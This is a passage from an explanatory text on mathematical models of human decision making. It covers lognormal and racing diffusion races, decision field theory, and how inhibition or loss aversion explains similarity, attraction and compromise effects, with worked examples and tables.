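A normal distribution extends below zero, so an accumulator sometimes gets a negative speed and never reaches its threshold. This happens often for a single accumulator. In the first word experiment, the estimates for common words imply a negative speed for the "non-word" accumulator on about three trials in four. This does no harm, since the "word" accumulator then has no competitor. The model fails only if every accumulator gets a negative speed, because it then predicts no response. Brown and Heathcote calculated that this affected less than 0.5% of trials in each of their five experiments, and note that people may well give that many meaningless responses anyway.

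Heathcote and Love repaired the fault by truncating the distribution of speeds. One version requires every speed to be positive, and another requires at least one to be. The fits and parameter estimates hardly differed from the original's, so the fault matters more for the model's logic than for its use.

### The lognormal race

The same paper by Heathcote and Love proposes a race in which negative speeds cannot occur. Let D be the distance to the threshold and V the speed, so that the finishing time is T = D/V. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

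ln T = ln D − ln V.

If ln D and ln V are both normal, so is ln T, and T has a lognormal distribution, which is always positive and skewed to the right. The formula for the winner is the same as before, but with lognormal densities. The model also allows the accumulators' finishing times to be correlated, which the LBA's formulas do not. Some correlation is plausible because both accumulators draw on the same stimulus.

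The drawback of this simplicity is that distance and speed enter the model only through their difference, so we cannot tell from the distribution of finishing times whether a person starts nearer the threshold or gathers evidence faster. The lognormal race also lacks the LBA's mechanism for fast errors, in which the wrong accumulator wins because it happens to start close to a low threshold. It instead produces fast errors by making the wrong accumulator more variable than the right one, so that the wrong one usually loses but is quick when it wins.

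Heathcote and Love compared the two models on 31,412 word judgements by 17 people, who worked in some blocks for speed and in others for accuracy. They fitted 64 versions of the lognormal race and 1,024 of the LBA to each person. The conventional LBA, which lets instructions change thresholds, starting points and non-decision time but not drift rates, reproduced only 20% of the difference in error rates between the two kinds of block. When the variability of the drift rates could also change with the instructions, the LBA reproduced 83% and the lognormal race 94%. Both models underestimated the spread of error times in the accuracy blocks, and the LBA fitted slightly better overall. Instructions to hurry seem to have changed how people took in the evidence as well as how much of it they waited for. That would count against the assumption in the brightness fits that drift rates stay the same.

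The accumulators in a race model need not all represent responses. Ranger, Much and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models*, model answering a test question as a race between solving it and giving up. The speed of solving depends on the test taker's ability, and the speed of giving up depends on their lack of persistence. In some versions, a third accumulator builds towards a definite wrong answer. All the finishing times are lognormal. If giving up finishes first, the person answers wrongly, guesses at random, or makes a guess informed by their progress so far, depending on the version.

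They applied the models to 543 people who took a 17-question reasoning test online with nothing at stake. Three accumulators fitted better than two, and random guessing fitted better than informed guessing. The estimated chance of a correct guess was about 0.18, compared with 0.125 for a blind choice among eight answers. Persistence was unrelated to ability. Giving up became more frequent on the later, harder questions even though each person's persistence was constant in the model, because harder questions take longer to solve and leave more time for the giving-up process to finish first. Since only the first process to finish is observed, the data provide little information about when someone who nearly always perseveres would have stopped, or about the ability of someone who nearly always gives up. Ranger and colleagues add that response times alone cannot establish that the second accumulator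 represents giving up, and they call for checks against separate measures of motivation.

### Putting the noise back

Tillman, Van Zandt and Logan took the opposite course to the LBA. In *Sequential sampling models without random between-trial variability* (2020) they object that random variation between trials helps a model to fit without explaining why one trial differs from the next. In their racing diffusion model each accumulator is a diffusion with a single threshold, and its mean drift rate is the same on every trial with the same stimulus. With noise of 1 and a start at zero, the density of its finishing time is

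f(t) = b / √(2πt³) · exp(−(vt − b)² / (2t)),

which is known as the Wald distribution. As long as v is positive the accumulator always finishes, and the formula for the winner again extends to any number of options.

The mirror-image argument for equal error and correct response times in the simple diffusion model does not apply here, because there is no single path to reflect. With mean drift rates of 4 for the correct response and 0.5 for the wrong one, as in a simulation by Tillman and colleagues, the formula above gives a ratio of errors to correct responses of exp(−3.5b) among the earliest responses and (0.5/4)², or 1/64, among the latest. With a threshold of 0.5, the ratio starts at 0.17 and falls, so errors tend to be fast. With a threshold of 2, it starts below 0.001 and rises, so errors tend to be slow. A change in caution alone therefore reverses the order of error and correct response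 times, as in the brightness experiment.

The size of the effect is less convincing, since errors in the simulation were at most 10 ms faster than correct responses. Letting the starting point vary between trials increased this advantage to 40 ms, about the smallest reported in published studies with fast errors. Tillman and colleagues fitted the model to several published data sets, including the brightness data, and it could account for accuracy and for the response time distributions of both correct responses and errors. So the racing diffusion model can do without variable drift rates, but it still seems to need a variable starting point to account for fast errors.

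### Answers on a continuous scale

People also choose from a continuum of possible answers, such as prices, directions and ratings. Hadian Rasanan, Evans and colleagues (2024) review several ways of extending accumulation to such answers in *Beyond discrete-choice options*. In Philip Smith's circular diffusion model, a point starts at the centre of a disc and drifts, with noise, in two dimensions until it reaches the rim. The place where it stops is the answer. With noise of 1, the precision of the answers equals the length of the drift vector times the radius of the disc, so greater caution, represented by a larger radius, brings the answers closer together. The model suits colours on a wheel or directions of movement, but it works less well for a scale from 0 to 100 because it would make the two ends neighbours.

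Ratcliff's spatially continuous model is closer to a race. Every position on the scale accumulates evidence, neighbouring positions share much of their noise, and the first position to reach the threshold is the answer. The model can predict answers that cluster in several places, whereas the circular model needs an extra mechanism to do so.

A third approach, the multiple anchored accumulation theory, uses a few accumulators and stops when the sum of their squares reaches a limit. Its implementation has no noise, like the LBA. With two accumulators that start from zero, the state moves in a straight line from the centre of a circle to its rim. The drift alone determines the answer, so the scatter in a person's answers to the same stimulus has to come from variation between trials. The theory uses the same accumulators to describe choices from a short list and answers on a continuum, which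 none of the diffusion models above was built to do.

Rating scales have two ends, and there is no correct answer when people use them to report their own feelings. Wu, Szűcs and colleagues (2026) adapted both diffusion models to these scales in *Extending evidence accumulation models to bounded continuous self-report data*. One version confines the moving point to a half-disc and bounces it off the flat edge. The other uses a hump-shaped profile of drift rates along a line, which takes account of the two ends. Neither has a usable formula for the joint distribution of answers and times, so Wu and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated data to estimate the parameters.

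Wu and colleagues fitted both versions to data from 215 people who won or lost £1 or £2 on each trial of a gambling task and then moved a slider between "negative" and "positive" to show how they felt. In both versions, people with a more distant threshold took longer and gave less variable ratings, which fits the usual interpretation of the threshold as caution. Both versions reproduced response times closely but did not capture the responses of people whose ratings clustered at the end of the scale or at "neutral". The researchers found that the half-disc version suited moderately spread ratings, and the other version suited tightly bunched or very widely scattered ones.

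## How does decision field theory describe deliberation?

Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend built decision field theory (DFT) to describe how a person's preference changes during deliberation. In the diffusion and race models, researchers estimate the drift rate from a person's responses. In the brightness experiment they could at least tie it to the proportion of white pixels, but a choice between two health insurance plans has no comparable physical measure. Even if we knew the expected utility of each plan, it would not tell us how the person's preference moves between reading the brochures and signing the form. In DFT, the drift rate and the within-trial noise both come from the options, as the person's attention moves among their good and bad points.

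The name recalls the psychologist Kurt Lewin, whose "field theory" of the 1930s dealt with inner conflict. According to *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002), the first version of DFT, in 1989, described conflicts between approaching and avoiding something and had no randomness. A 1992 paper added random fluctuation, and a 1993 paper applied the theory to choices with uncertain outcomes. Conflict remains part of the theory through the threshold, which Busemeyer and Townsend interpret as a constant tendency to hold back from acting. The person acts only when preference for one action is strong enough to overcome this tendency.

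### From attention to preference

Busemeyer and Johnson (2003), in *Computational models of decision making*, imagine someone choosing a prison sentence for a young offender. The offender's kind face comes to mind, and a thirty-year sentence looks like a wasted life. Then the person remembers a parolee who committed a horrible crime, and a short sentence looks dangerous. Each thought makes one sentence look better than the others and shifts the person's preference slightly towards it.

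Suppose a person is choosing between two insurance plans. Plan A is cheap but offers poor care, and plan B is expensive but offers good care. On a scale where higher is better, A scores 5 on cost and 1 on quality, and B scores 1 on cost and 5 on quality. The person thinks about one attribute at a time, cost 60% of the time and quality 40%. Plan A looks better than B by 4 points when the person thinks about cost, and worse by 4 when they think about quality. This momentary advantage or disadvantage is plan A's valence, and the running total of its valences is its preference state.

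For any number of options and attributes, Busemeyer and Diederich write this as two equations:

V(t) = C·M·W(t),

P(t + h) = S·P(t) + V(t + h).

Here h is the length of one moment, V(t) lists the valences of the options at time t, and P(t) lists their preference states.

M holds the values, with a row for each option and a column for each thing the person can attend to. Its rows here are (5, 1) for plan A and (1, 5) for plan B. In a choice between gambles, the columns are the events that determine the payoffs. If the cost and quality of a plan also depended on whether the person fell ill, M would need four columns, for cost when ill, cost when well, quality when ill, and quality when well.

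W(t) holds the attention weights at time t. It is (1, 0) when the person thinks about cost and (0, 1) when the person thinks about quality. Its average over time, (0.6, 0.4), corresponds to the fixed importance weights of an ordinary utility model. For gambles, the average weight of an event is the person's subjective probability that it will happen.

The matrix C compares the options. With two options, its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so multiplying by C gives each option's value minus the other's. When the person thinks about cost, M·W is (5, 1), so the valences are +4 for A and −4 for B.

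S controls how much of the existing preference carries over to the next moment. Its diagonal entries set how much of its own preference each option keeps. The other entries let preference for one option reduce preference for another, and Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001) use them in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* to model choices among three or more options. With only two options, the valences are always equal and opposite. If the preferences also start out equal and opposite, they stay that way, so a single total moving between two thresholds can represent both.

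Deliberation can end in two ways. If an employer has staff sign for a plan on a set date, each person takes whichever plan they prefer at that moment. If staff can instead post the form whenever they are ready, each person decides when their preference for one plan reaches the threshold θ.

### The insurance choice as a random walk

Suppose the person starts with no preference and forgets nothing. At each moment, the total for plan A rises by 4 with probability 0.6 or falls by 4 with probability 0.4. With thresholds at +12 and −12, the person chooses A after three more thoughts about cost than about quality. The mirror-image argument for the diffusion model also applies here, so the odds of choosing A are (0.6/0.4)³, or 3.375 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The total ends at an average of 6.5 and rises by an average of 0.8 per moment, so the decision takes 8.1 moments on average.

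| Starting preference for A | Threshold | Person chooses A | Mean number of moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 0 | 24 | 92% | 25.2 |
| −8 | 12 | 37% | 6.0 |
| −8 | 24 | 81% | 28.5 |

The average valence of 0.8 acts as the drift rate, and the standard deviation of the valence, 3.9, acts as the noise. With these two numbers, the diffusion model's formula for errors gives 78% and 92% for the first two rows, almost the same as the exact walk. A threshold also does better than a deadline that allows the same average time, because the person can stop early when thoughts agree and continue when they conflict. If the person had to decide after exactly 25 moments, A would be ahead only 85% of the time.

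The lower half of the table is for someone who already has plan B and leans towards keeping it. This person usually stays with B after little deliberation and usually switches to A after more. Busemeyer and Townsend give a similar example of a customer who picks a familiar product when hurried and a better new one when not.

Busemeyer and Townsend proved that, for a person who starts without a preference, a higher threshold always makes the option with the higher average valence more likely to be chosen, as long as that average outweighs any fading of earlier thoughts. Time pressure should therefore move choices closer to fifty-fifty if it lowers the threshold. *Decision making under time pressure* (Dror, Busemeyer and Basola, 1999) tested this in a risk-taking task. Under time pressure, participants took fewer chances when the risk was low and more when it was high. A general shift towards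 caution or recklessness would have changed risk-taking in the same direction at both levels of risk, so a lower threshold explains the result better.

### Thoughts that fade and thoughts that snowball

So far, the person's first thought has counted as much as the last. If instead only 90% of the total survives from one moment to the next, a thought from ten moments ago counts 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, as much as a new one. Modellers call this leak. If the total instead grew by 10% at each moment, a thought from ten moments ago would count 2.6 times as much as a new one, and an early lead would tend to keep growing. Busemeyer and Diederich exclude this kind of growth because the total would increase without limit if no threshold stopped it. Busemeyer and Johnson nevertheless allow slight growth in an example where someone chooses between a gamble and a sure thing. In their example, each option slightly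 inhibits the other, and together these effects multiply the total by 1.01 at each moment.

As the moments become shorter, the two-option process becomes a diffusion whose drift depends on where the total is. If x is the total, d the average valence and λ the rate of leak, the drift is

d − λx.

When λ is positive, the total drifts towards d/λ and tends to return when noise carries it away. This is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which George Uhlenbeck and Leonard Ornstein developed in 1930 in their work on Brownian motion. When λ = 0, the process is the simple diffusion model. If the noise shrinks to nothing and the total moves to its resting level instantly, the person always takes the option with the higher expected utility. Busemeyer and Townsend therefore treat expected utility theory as a special case of decision field theory.

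Leak offers another explanation for the ceiling on accuracy that Ratcliff explained with variable drift rates. In the insurance example with 90% retention, the total for A settles at an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 9, so A is ahead only about 81% of the time, however long the person waits before answering. Busemeyer and Townsend proposed fitting a model with both leak and variable drift, then removing each in turn to see which one is needed to fit the data.

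### When choices are not consistent

In DFT, how reliably people choose the better option depends on how much the comparison swings as attention moves, as well as on how much better the option is. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and González-Vallejo (2009), in *Cognitive Models of Choice*, use a short formula from the 1993 paper for the probability of choosing X over Y without leak or an initial preference:

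P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2θd/σ)),

where d is the average advantage of X over Y, σ is the standard deviation of the valence difference, and the threshold θ is in units of σ.

For example, a person might choose among three gambles on a coin toss. Gamble X pays $14 for heads and $10 for tails, Y pays $11 either way, and Z pays nothing for heads and $20 for tails. The person values money at face value, attends equally to heads and tails, and has a threshold of 1.

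| Pair | Difference if heads | Difference if tails | Average | Standard deviation | Person chooses the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | +3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| Y and Z | +11 | −9 | 1 | 10 | 55% |
| X and Z | +14 | −10 | 2 | 12 | 58% |

X's average payoff exceeds Z's by twice as much as it exceeds Y's. Yet the person chooses X less often over Z than over Y, because thinking of heads strongly favors one of X and Z, while thinking of tails strongly favors the other. This violates a principle called strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, the principle requires them to choose X over Z at least as often as they make either of those choices. Luce's rule implies this principle and, given the 73% and 55% for the other two pairs, would predict 77% for X over Z. Busemeyer and Diederich cite 1994 experiments by Barbara Mellers and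 Karen Biagini that found systematic violations of the kind DFT predicts, in which similar options are easier to tell apart.

A weaker principle requires only that a person who chooses X over Y and Y over Z more than half the time also chooses X over Z more than half the time. This must hold in DFT when the person starts without a preference. The average advantage of X over Z is the sum of the other two average advantages, so it is positive, and noise can move the choice probability towards 50% but never past it. Researchers have occasionally reported violations, and Busemeyer and Diederich concede that their theory cannot explain them. Scheibehenne and colleagues think that such violations occur only in very special circumstances. The prediction also depends on the person comparing values by simple subtraction. Busemeyer and Townsend describe a version in which an advantage on one attribute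 need not be a simple difference, and in that version the principle can fail.

### Attention that starts on one attribute

In the insurance example, what the person thought about at one moment had no bearing on what they thought about next. Such a person takes 8.1 moments on average, whether they choose plan A or plan B. But Busemeyer and Diederich cite work by William Petrusic and Donald Jamieson (1978) showing that real people take longer, on average, to choose an option they choose less often. This finding rules out all models in which the average time does not depend on the option chosen.

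Diederich (1997), in *Dynamic-stochastic models for decision-making under time constraints*, introduced a version of the theory in which the valences for each attribute have their own average and noise. At each moment, attention has some probability of staying on the current attribute and otherwise switches to another. Diederich also assumed that people usually begin with the attribute that matters most to them.

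Suppose the person always starts by thinking about cost and, at each later moment, has a 90% chance of staying on the same attribute. With the threshold at 12, the person now chooses plan A 86% of the time, after 3.2 moments on average, and plan B 14% of the time, after 6.2 moments. Plan A usually wins before attention moves. Plan B can win only after attention has shifted to quality and stayed there long enough to undo A's early lead. Busemeyer and Diederich show that the difference in decision time disappears if attention never switches, and also if it switches so fast that the two attributes blend into one.

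The same mechanism allows preferences to reverse under time pressure. Suppose plan B's quality advantage rises to 12 points while A's cost advantage stays at 4. Attention still starts on cost and has a 90% probability of staying put. The table gives the exact results for this walk.

| Threshold | Person chooses A |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 12 | 82% |
| 24 | 64% |
| 48 | 41% |

With the lowest threshold, the person decides on the first thought, which is always about cost. As the threshold rises, the person has more time to consider quality and comes to prefer B. Busemeyer and Diederich write that such reversals tend to occur in experiments when the most important attribute slightly favours one option and a less important one strongly favours the other, citing Ola Svenson and Anne Edland's (1987) study of choices under time pressure.

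Neither finding shows that attention is the cause. Variation in drift rate from trial to trial also makes the less frequent response slower, as it does for errors in perceptual tasks, and an initial leaning towards one option can produce a reversal by itself, as in the earlier table. But if the person has no initial leaning and no preferred place to start, a reversal contradicts the theory, because a higher threshold could then only strengthen the preference the person already shows. The attention account also makes predictions that the others do not. In Diederich's (2019) *Multi-stage models*, people work through the attributes one after another, and choice probabilities and times depend on the order of the attributes and how long attention stays with each. An experimenter can therefore test the account by controlling the order in which people see the attributes.

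### Choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on another

People sometimes choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. This should not happen if each gamble has a fixed utility and its price is the amount of money with the same utility. Amos Tversky and colleagues proposed in 1988 that people weigh the attributes differently when choosing than when pricing. Busemeyer and Townsend instead keep the same values for both tasks and describe how a person arrives at a price.

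In this account of pricing, a person compares a trial price with the gamble, using the same accumulation process as in a choice. They raise the price by a fixed step if they prefer the gamble, or lower it if they prefer the money, and then compare again. Each time the preference state passes through zero, there is a small chance that the person feels indifferent, stops the search and reports the current price.

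A rough calculation shows how this can reverse a preference. One gamble offers a 90% chance of $5 and the other a 10% chance of $40. Their average payoffs are $4.50 and $4.00, so a person who values money at face value will choose the safer one slightly more often. Suppose the person starts each search midway between the worst and the best payoff, at $2.50 for the safer gamble and $20 for the riskier one. When the price is far from the average payoff, the person clearly prefers either the price or the gamble, and the price moves towards the average. Indifference becomes likely once the gap between the price and the average is small relative to the standard deviation of the payoffs, which is $1.50 for the safer gamble and $12 for the riskier one. If the person typically stops when the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, the safer gamble gets a price of about $4.13 and the riskier one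 a price of $7.

The predicted price depends heavily on the starting price. If the search for the riskier gamble had started at zero, the same calculation would give about $1. Experimenters can test this part of the account by setting the first price on the dial that participants turn. Busemeyer and Diederich report that the theory matched both the choice probabilities and the prices in a 1992 study by Busemeyer and William Goldstein. The theory also predicts the whole distribution of prices that people give, whereas the explanation based on changing weights predicts only which gamble gets the higher average price.

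### A contest with proportional differences

Scheibehenne and colleagues tested DFT against the proportional difference model, which can also explain violations of strong stochastic transitivity. In this model, which Claudia González-Vallejo published in 2002, people compare options attribute by attribute and judge each difference as a proportion of a standard, such as the larger of the two amounts. They do this once, without accumulating evidence. Suppose one gamble on a coin toss pays $0.40 for heads and $10 for tails, and another pays $0.10 and $20. The first is 75% better for heads and 50% worse for tails by this measure, so the proportional difference model predicts that people will usually choose it. DFT predicts a preference for the second because its $10 advantage for tails is far larger than its 30-cent disadvantage for heads.

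In the first experiment, 36 students in Berlin each made 180 choices between two gambles. Half the pairs offered gains and half losses, and one of the two outcomes had a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. The students knew that the computer would play out one of their chosen gambles and that 5% of the result would count towards their pay. Scheibehenne and colleagues used a simplified DFT, in which the value of an outcome is the amount of money and the average attention to it is its probability. This left the threshold as the only parameter to estimate for each person at each level of probability, while the rival model needed two parameters.

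DFT and the proportional difference model described the choices about equally well, scoring 101 and 105 on a measure of misfit for which random guessing scores 250. After a penalty for the number of parameters, DFT scored better for 29 of the 36 students.

For the second experiment, Scheibehenne and colleagues generated 6,000 random pairs of gambles and picked the 180 on which the two models disagreed most, using the parameters from the first experiment. A new group of 36 students then chose between the gambles in each pair, and the researchers did not refit the models to these choices. DFT scored 176 and the proportional difference model scored 314, which is worse than random guessing. In the 134 pairs where the models predicted opposite choices, the students made the choice DFT predicted 78% of the time. DFT predicted the choices of 35 of the 36 students better than the other model did.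 Its predictions were least accurate when one outcome had a probability of only 10%, missing the observed proportions by an average of 21 percentage points.

This is strong evidence against the proportional difference model for gambles, but weaker evidence for accumulation. The simplified DFT always predicts that the gamble with the higher average payoff is the more likely choice, and the students chose that gamble 80% of the time in the second experiment. Scheibehenne and colleagues fitted only the choices, not the response times. Their formula is a smooth function of the average difference divided by its standard deviation, and a static model with the same formula would have fitted the choices equally well. The experiments therefore support DFT's account of why some choices are harder than others, but they don't show whether people make them by adding up momentary comparisons.

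Gambles also suit DFT because every outcome is in the same currency. When products range in price from $50 to $1,000 and in quality from one to five stars, proportions make it easy to compare differences in dollars with differences in stars. DFT first requires subjective values for both, and Scheibehenne and colleagues expect the proportional difference model to do better with such choices.

### Where the values come from

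A general objection to DFT is that it needs these subjective values. The theory describes what people do with values and attention weights but does not explain why a plan is worth 5 on cost or why cost gets 60% of the attention. Busemeyer and Johnson attribute the values to a motivational system outside their model. If researchers must estimate both the values and the weights from the choices they want to explain, DFT may seem to add parameters to expected utility theory without explaining much more.

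Busemeyer and Diederich reply that any weighted utility model also needs the values and average weights, and that Thurstone's model needs the variances and covariances as well. DFT adds only the feedback matrix and, where relevant, a threshold, a starting preference or a probability of switching attention. The same set of parameters must then predict choices at every deliberation time, as well as decision times and prices. Researchers can estimate the parameters from one kind of data and predict another, as Scheibehenne and colleagues did with new gambles. For gambles, the values and weights can be taken from the payoffs and probabilities alone. With the threshold set to 1 for everyone and no parameters estimated, the simplified DFT matched 87% of the choices in the first experiment and had a misfit of 133, against 209 for a parameter-free version of its rival.

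The reply holds only if researchers collect more than choices. As in the diffusion model, they need decision times to separate a high threshold from a strong preference. Busemeyer and Townsend calculated that with two gambles, choice probabilities (including indifference), mean times, and the means and variances of prices would provide nine numbers to estimate eight parameters. Ten gambles would provide 245 numbers for 184 parameters. In these counts, each pair of gambles has its own average valence, noise, leak and starting preference. Deriving the average valence and noise from a single set of values and attention weights, as in the insurance example, leaves far fewer parameters and makes the test much stricter.

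## Why can adding a third option change a choice?

Suppose the person choosing between a cheap insurance plan and a good one hears about a third plan. If every plan had a fixed strength, as in Luce's rule, the new plan would take choices from the other two in proportion to their strengths and leave their order unchanged. Real choices often break this pattern, because a new option can take nearly all its choices from one rival or even make a rival more popular. Psychologists call such changes context effects, and explaining three of them at once has become a standard test for accumulator models of choice among several options.

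### Three context effects

Cars that differ in quality and economy illustrate all three. Car A has high quality and poor economy, and car B has the reverse. Suppose 55% of buyers choose A when only these two cars are on offer.

The similarity effect appears when a maker brings out car S, which closely resembles A and is about as good. In Roe and colleagues' example, the buyers who used to choose A split evenly between A and S, giving each car 27.5% of all choices. B keeps its 45% and becomes the most popular car. Under Luce's rule, with S as strong as A, B would fall to 29% and stay behind A. The effect violates independence from irrelevant alternatives, the principle that if people choose A more often than B from a small set, they must also do so from any larger set that contains both. Amos Tversky found the effect in 1972 in choices among college applicants and among gambles.

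In the attraction effect, the new car, D, is slightly worse than A on both quality and economy but still has higher quality than B. Hardly anyone buys D, yet A's share rises. Huber, Payne and Puto reported this in 1982, and it happened whether A had been less popular than B, equally popular or more popular. The effect violates the principle of regularity, under which adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing an existing one.

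In the compromise effect, people favor car C, which lies halfway between A and B. People offered any two of the three cars choose each half the time, but when offered all three, they choose C more often than A or B. This also breaks independence, which implies that options that tie in pairs also tie in a larger set. It need not break regularity, because C's share can exceed a third and still be below the 50% it gets in a pair.

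In a random utility model, such as Thurstone's, each option's value fluctuates, and the person chooses the option whose value is highest at the moment. Such a model can produce the similarity effect if the values of A and S rise and fall together, but it cannot produce the attraction effect, which violates regularity. A person who chooses A from all three cars must value A above both B and D at that moment, and so would also have chosen A over B alone. Adding D therefore cannot raise A's share. This argument assumes that the values of A and B have the same distribution whether or not D is available, and a theory of the attraction effect has to give up that assumption.

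Tversky's explanation of the similarity effect, in which people eliminate options one feature at a time, also obeys regularity. A later model by Tversky and Simonson explains the attraction and compromise effects, but Roe and colleagues proved that it cannot explain the similarity effect. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote (2014), in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, list studies that found at least one of these effects outside shopping, in choices among job candidates, gambles, romantic partners and shapes on a screen.

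### Decision field theory with three options

Roe and colleagues extended decision field theory to any number of options, still assuming that attention moves from one attribute to another. With three options, the valence of each option is its value on the attended attribute minus the average value of the other two.

Attention alone can produce the similarity effect. Busemeyer and Diederich calculated choices between the two insurance plans, which score (5, 1) and (1, 5) on cost and quality, and then added a near-copy of plan A that scores (4.9, 1.1). Their calculation assumes that the person thinks about cost 60% of the time, that preferences neither leak nor inhibit one another, and that each plan has some random noise of its own. The threshold is measured in standard deviations of the momentary comparison.

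| Threshold | Plans on offer | Plan A | Near-copy of A | Plan B | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two | 58% | – | 42% | 0.99 |
| 1 | three | 31% | 29% | 40% | 1.05 |
| 2.5 | two | 69% | – | 31% | 5.94 |
| 2.5 | three | 37% | 34% | 29% | 6.43 |

Thoughts about cost raise A and its copy together, while thoughts about quality raise only B. The copy therefore takes its choices almost entirely from A, and B loses only 2 percentage points at either threshold. At the lower threshold, this puts B in first place. At the higher threshold, A began with a larger lead and keeps a small one. The model also predicts that people who choose B take about a sixth less time than people who choose A or its copy, at either threshold.

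The attraction effect requires inhibition, in which preference for one option reduces preference for another. Roe and colleagues assume that similar options inhibit each other more strongly than dissimilar ones. They score car A at 1 on economy and 3 on quality, car B at 3 and 1, and the inferior car D at 0.5 and 2.5. If the person gives each attribute 45% of their attention and irrelevant features the rest, the average valence is +0.225 for both A and B, and −0.45 for D. Each preference keeps 94% of its value from one moment to the next.

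| Average preference after long deliberation | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inhibition | 3.75 | 3.75 | −7.5 |
| Inhibition of 0.025 between A and D, 0.001 between other pairs | 8.3 | 3.8 | −11.0 |

Inhibition subtracts a fraction of each rival's preference from the option's own. D's preference is negative, so subtracting a fraction of it raises A's preference, which then lowers D's further. B does not gain much because it is too different from D. With these settings, A's predicted share rises from 50% to 69% when D joins the set. Busemeyer and Johnson compare the process to vision, where inhibition between neighbouring cells sharpens the edge between light and dark areas.

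In the compromise effect, all three cars have an average valence of zero, so inhibition cannot raise the average preference for C, but it does affect the fluctuations. C inhibits both of its neighbours strongly, while A and B are too far apart to affect each other much. When preference for C happens to rise, preference for both A and B falls, and vice versa. A and B therefore tend to be ahead at the same moments and split the choices made then, while C does not have to split the choices made when it is ahead. The compromise effect thus works like the similarity effect, except that inhibition, rather than attention, makes two options move together.

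Roe and colleagues varied the strength of inhibition and the amount of noise over a 22 by 22 grid and found all three effects together across large parts of it. The theory therefore does not depend on one particular pair of values, but it does depend on inhibition behaving as they assume.

### Objections to inhibition by distance

Usher and McClelland (2004), in *Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice*, raise several objections to this use of inhibition. Neurons cannot fire at a rate below zero, so in many neural network models a unit with negative activation sends no signal. In decision field theory, however, such a unit raises the activation of its neighbours. McClelland had run into this problem in a model of word recognition, where an active word pushed all the others below zero and they then excited one another until the whole network oscillated.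 Usher and McClelland expect the same problem if many similar options compete in decision field theory.

Busemeyer and Johnson describe the boost that D gives A as disinhibition. In their account, zero represents a resting level of activity, and an option below that level inhibits its neighbours less than usual. This answers the point about firing rates as long as preferences stay fairly close to the resting level, but the model could still oscillate.

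Roe and colleagues also give no formula for how inhibition falls with distance. They set its strength to 0.025 both between A and its near neighbours and between A and the much more distant compromise car. Stronger inhibition weakens the similarity effect but is necessary for the compromise effect, so a single formula may not give both effects their observed size. Hotaling, Busemeyer and Li replied in 2010 with a measure of distance under which inhibition falls slowly as options trade one attribute against another, and quickly as one option becomes simply better than the other. By this measure, a compromise can still count as close to both extremes.

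Inhibition can also make the model unstable. The gap between two options with equal inhibition is multiplied at each moment by the sum of the memory and the inhibition. With a memory of 0.94 and an inhibition of 0.025, this sum is 0.965, so the gap shrinks. But when Roe and colleagues compare different kinds of inferior car, they also use a memory of 0.95 with an inhibition of 0.09, which makes the gap grow by 4% at each moment. Without a threshold to end this growth, the preferences would increase without limit.

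Usher and McClelland also point to the effect of owning something. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch, people who could choose freely between a mug and a chocolate bar split 56% to 44%. Among people who had already received one of the two, 90% kept it when offered the other in exchange. Inhibition cannot explain this, because the mug and the chocolate bar inhibit each other equally. Busemeyer and Townsend give the owned item a head start, but that advantage fades during deliberation. Usher and McClelland note that, for years, drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania showed a similar attachment to the type of car insurance they already had.

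### Loss aversion in a leaky race

Usher and McClelland's alternative adds two assumptions to their leaky competing accumulator. Attention moves between attributes, as in decision field theory, and people weigh a disadvantage more heavily than an advantage of the same size, which is known as loss aversion. If x_i is the activation of option i, then

x_i(t + 1) = ρ·x_i(t) + (1 − ρ)·[I_i(t) − β·Σ x_j(t) + noise],

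where the sum runs over the other options. The fraction ρ, set at 0.94, is what survives of the old activation, and β is the strength of inhibition, which is the same for every pair. Any activation that would fall below zero becomes zero.

The input I_i(t) compares option i with each rival on the attended attribute and adds a constant of 0.75. An advantage of size d counts as z = ln(1 + d), and an equal disadvantage as −(z + z²). On scales from 0 to 1, let A score 0.15 on economy and 0.85 on quality, B the reverse, and C 0.5 on both. A difference of 0.35 then counts as +0.30 or −0.39, and a difference of 0.7 as +0.53 or −0.81. Large trade-offs therefore reduce an option's input more than small ones. C has only small trade-offs with its rivals, while A and B have a large one with each other. If the person attends equally to the two attributes, the average input is 0.66 for C and 0.56 for each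 of A and B, which produces the compromise effect.

If the inferior car D, at 0.1 and 0.8, replaces C, the average input is 0.66 for A and 0.51 for B, because B now has two distant rivals and A has one. D's average input is also about 0.51, but D is almost never chosen because A's input is higher whichever attribute the person is considering.

Loss aversion also penalises the dissimilar option, B, in the similarity effect, so the model needs shifts in attention to offset the penalty. As attention shifts, the activations of the similar options, A and S, rise and fall together, and B is sometimes the only option with high activation. This works only if activation leaks. In a simulation with almost perfect memory, these fluctuations averaged out and the dissimilar car's share fell to 12%.

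The two models make very similar predictions about what happens as a third car goes from being a serious rival of A to being clearly worse than A.

| Third car | A's share, decision field theory | B's share, decision field theory | A's share, leaky accumulator | B's share, leaky accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious rival | 33% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| Somewhat worse | 50% | 42% | 49% | 37% |
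| Worse still | 57% | 40% | 58% | 36% |
| Clearly inferior | 61% | 38% | 61% | 36% |

In an experiment of this kind, Huber and Puto found that B's share changed very little. This result is consistent with both models, because the changes they predict, 5 points and 1 point, are hard to tell apart. Usher and McClelland suggest a more decisive test that replaces the serious rival with a car worse than A on both attributes. B's share should then fall by about 13 points under decision field theory and by about 2 under their own model. The models also make different predictions about the compromise option's share as the two extremes move further from it. The share should grow if loss aversion causes the effect, because trade-offs become larger, but shrink if inhibition causes it, because distant options inhibit each other less.

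### Preferences that enter as drift rates

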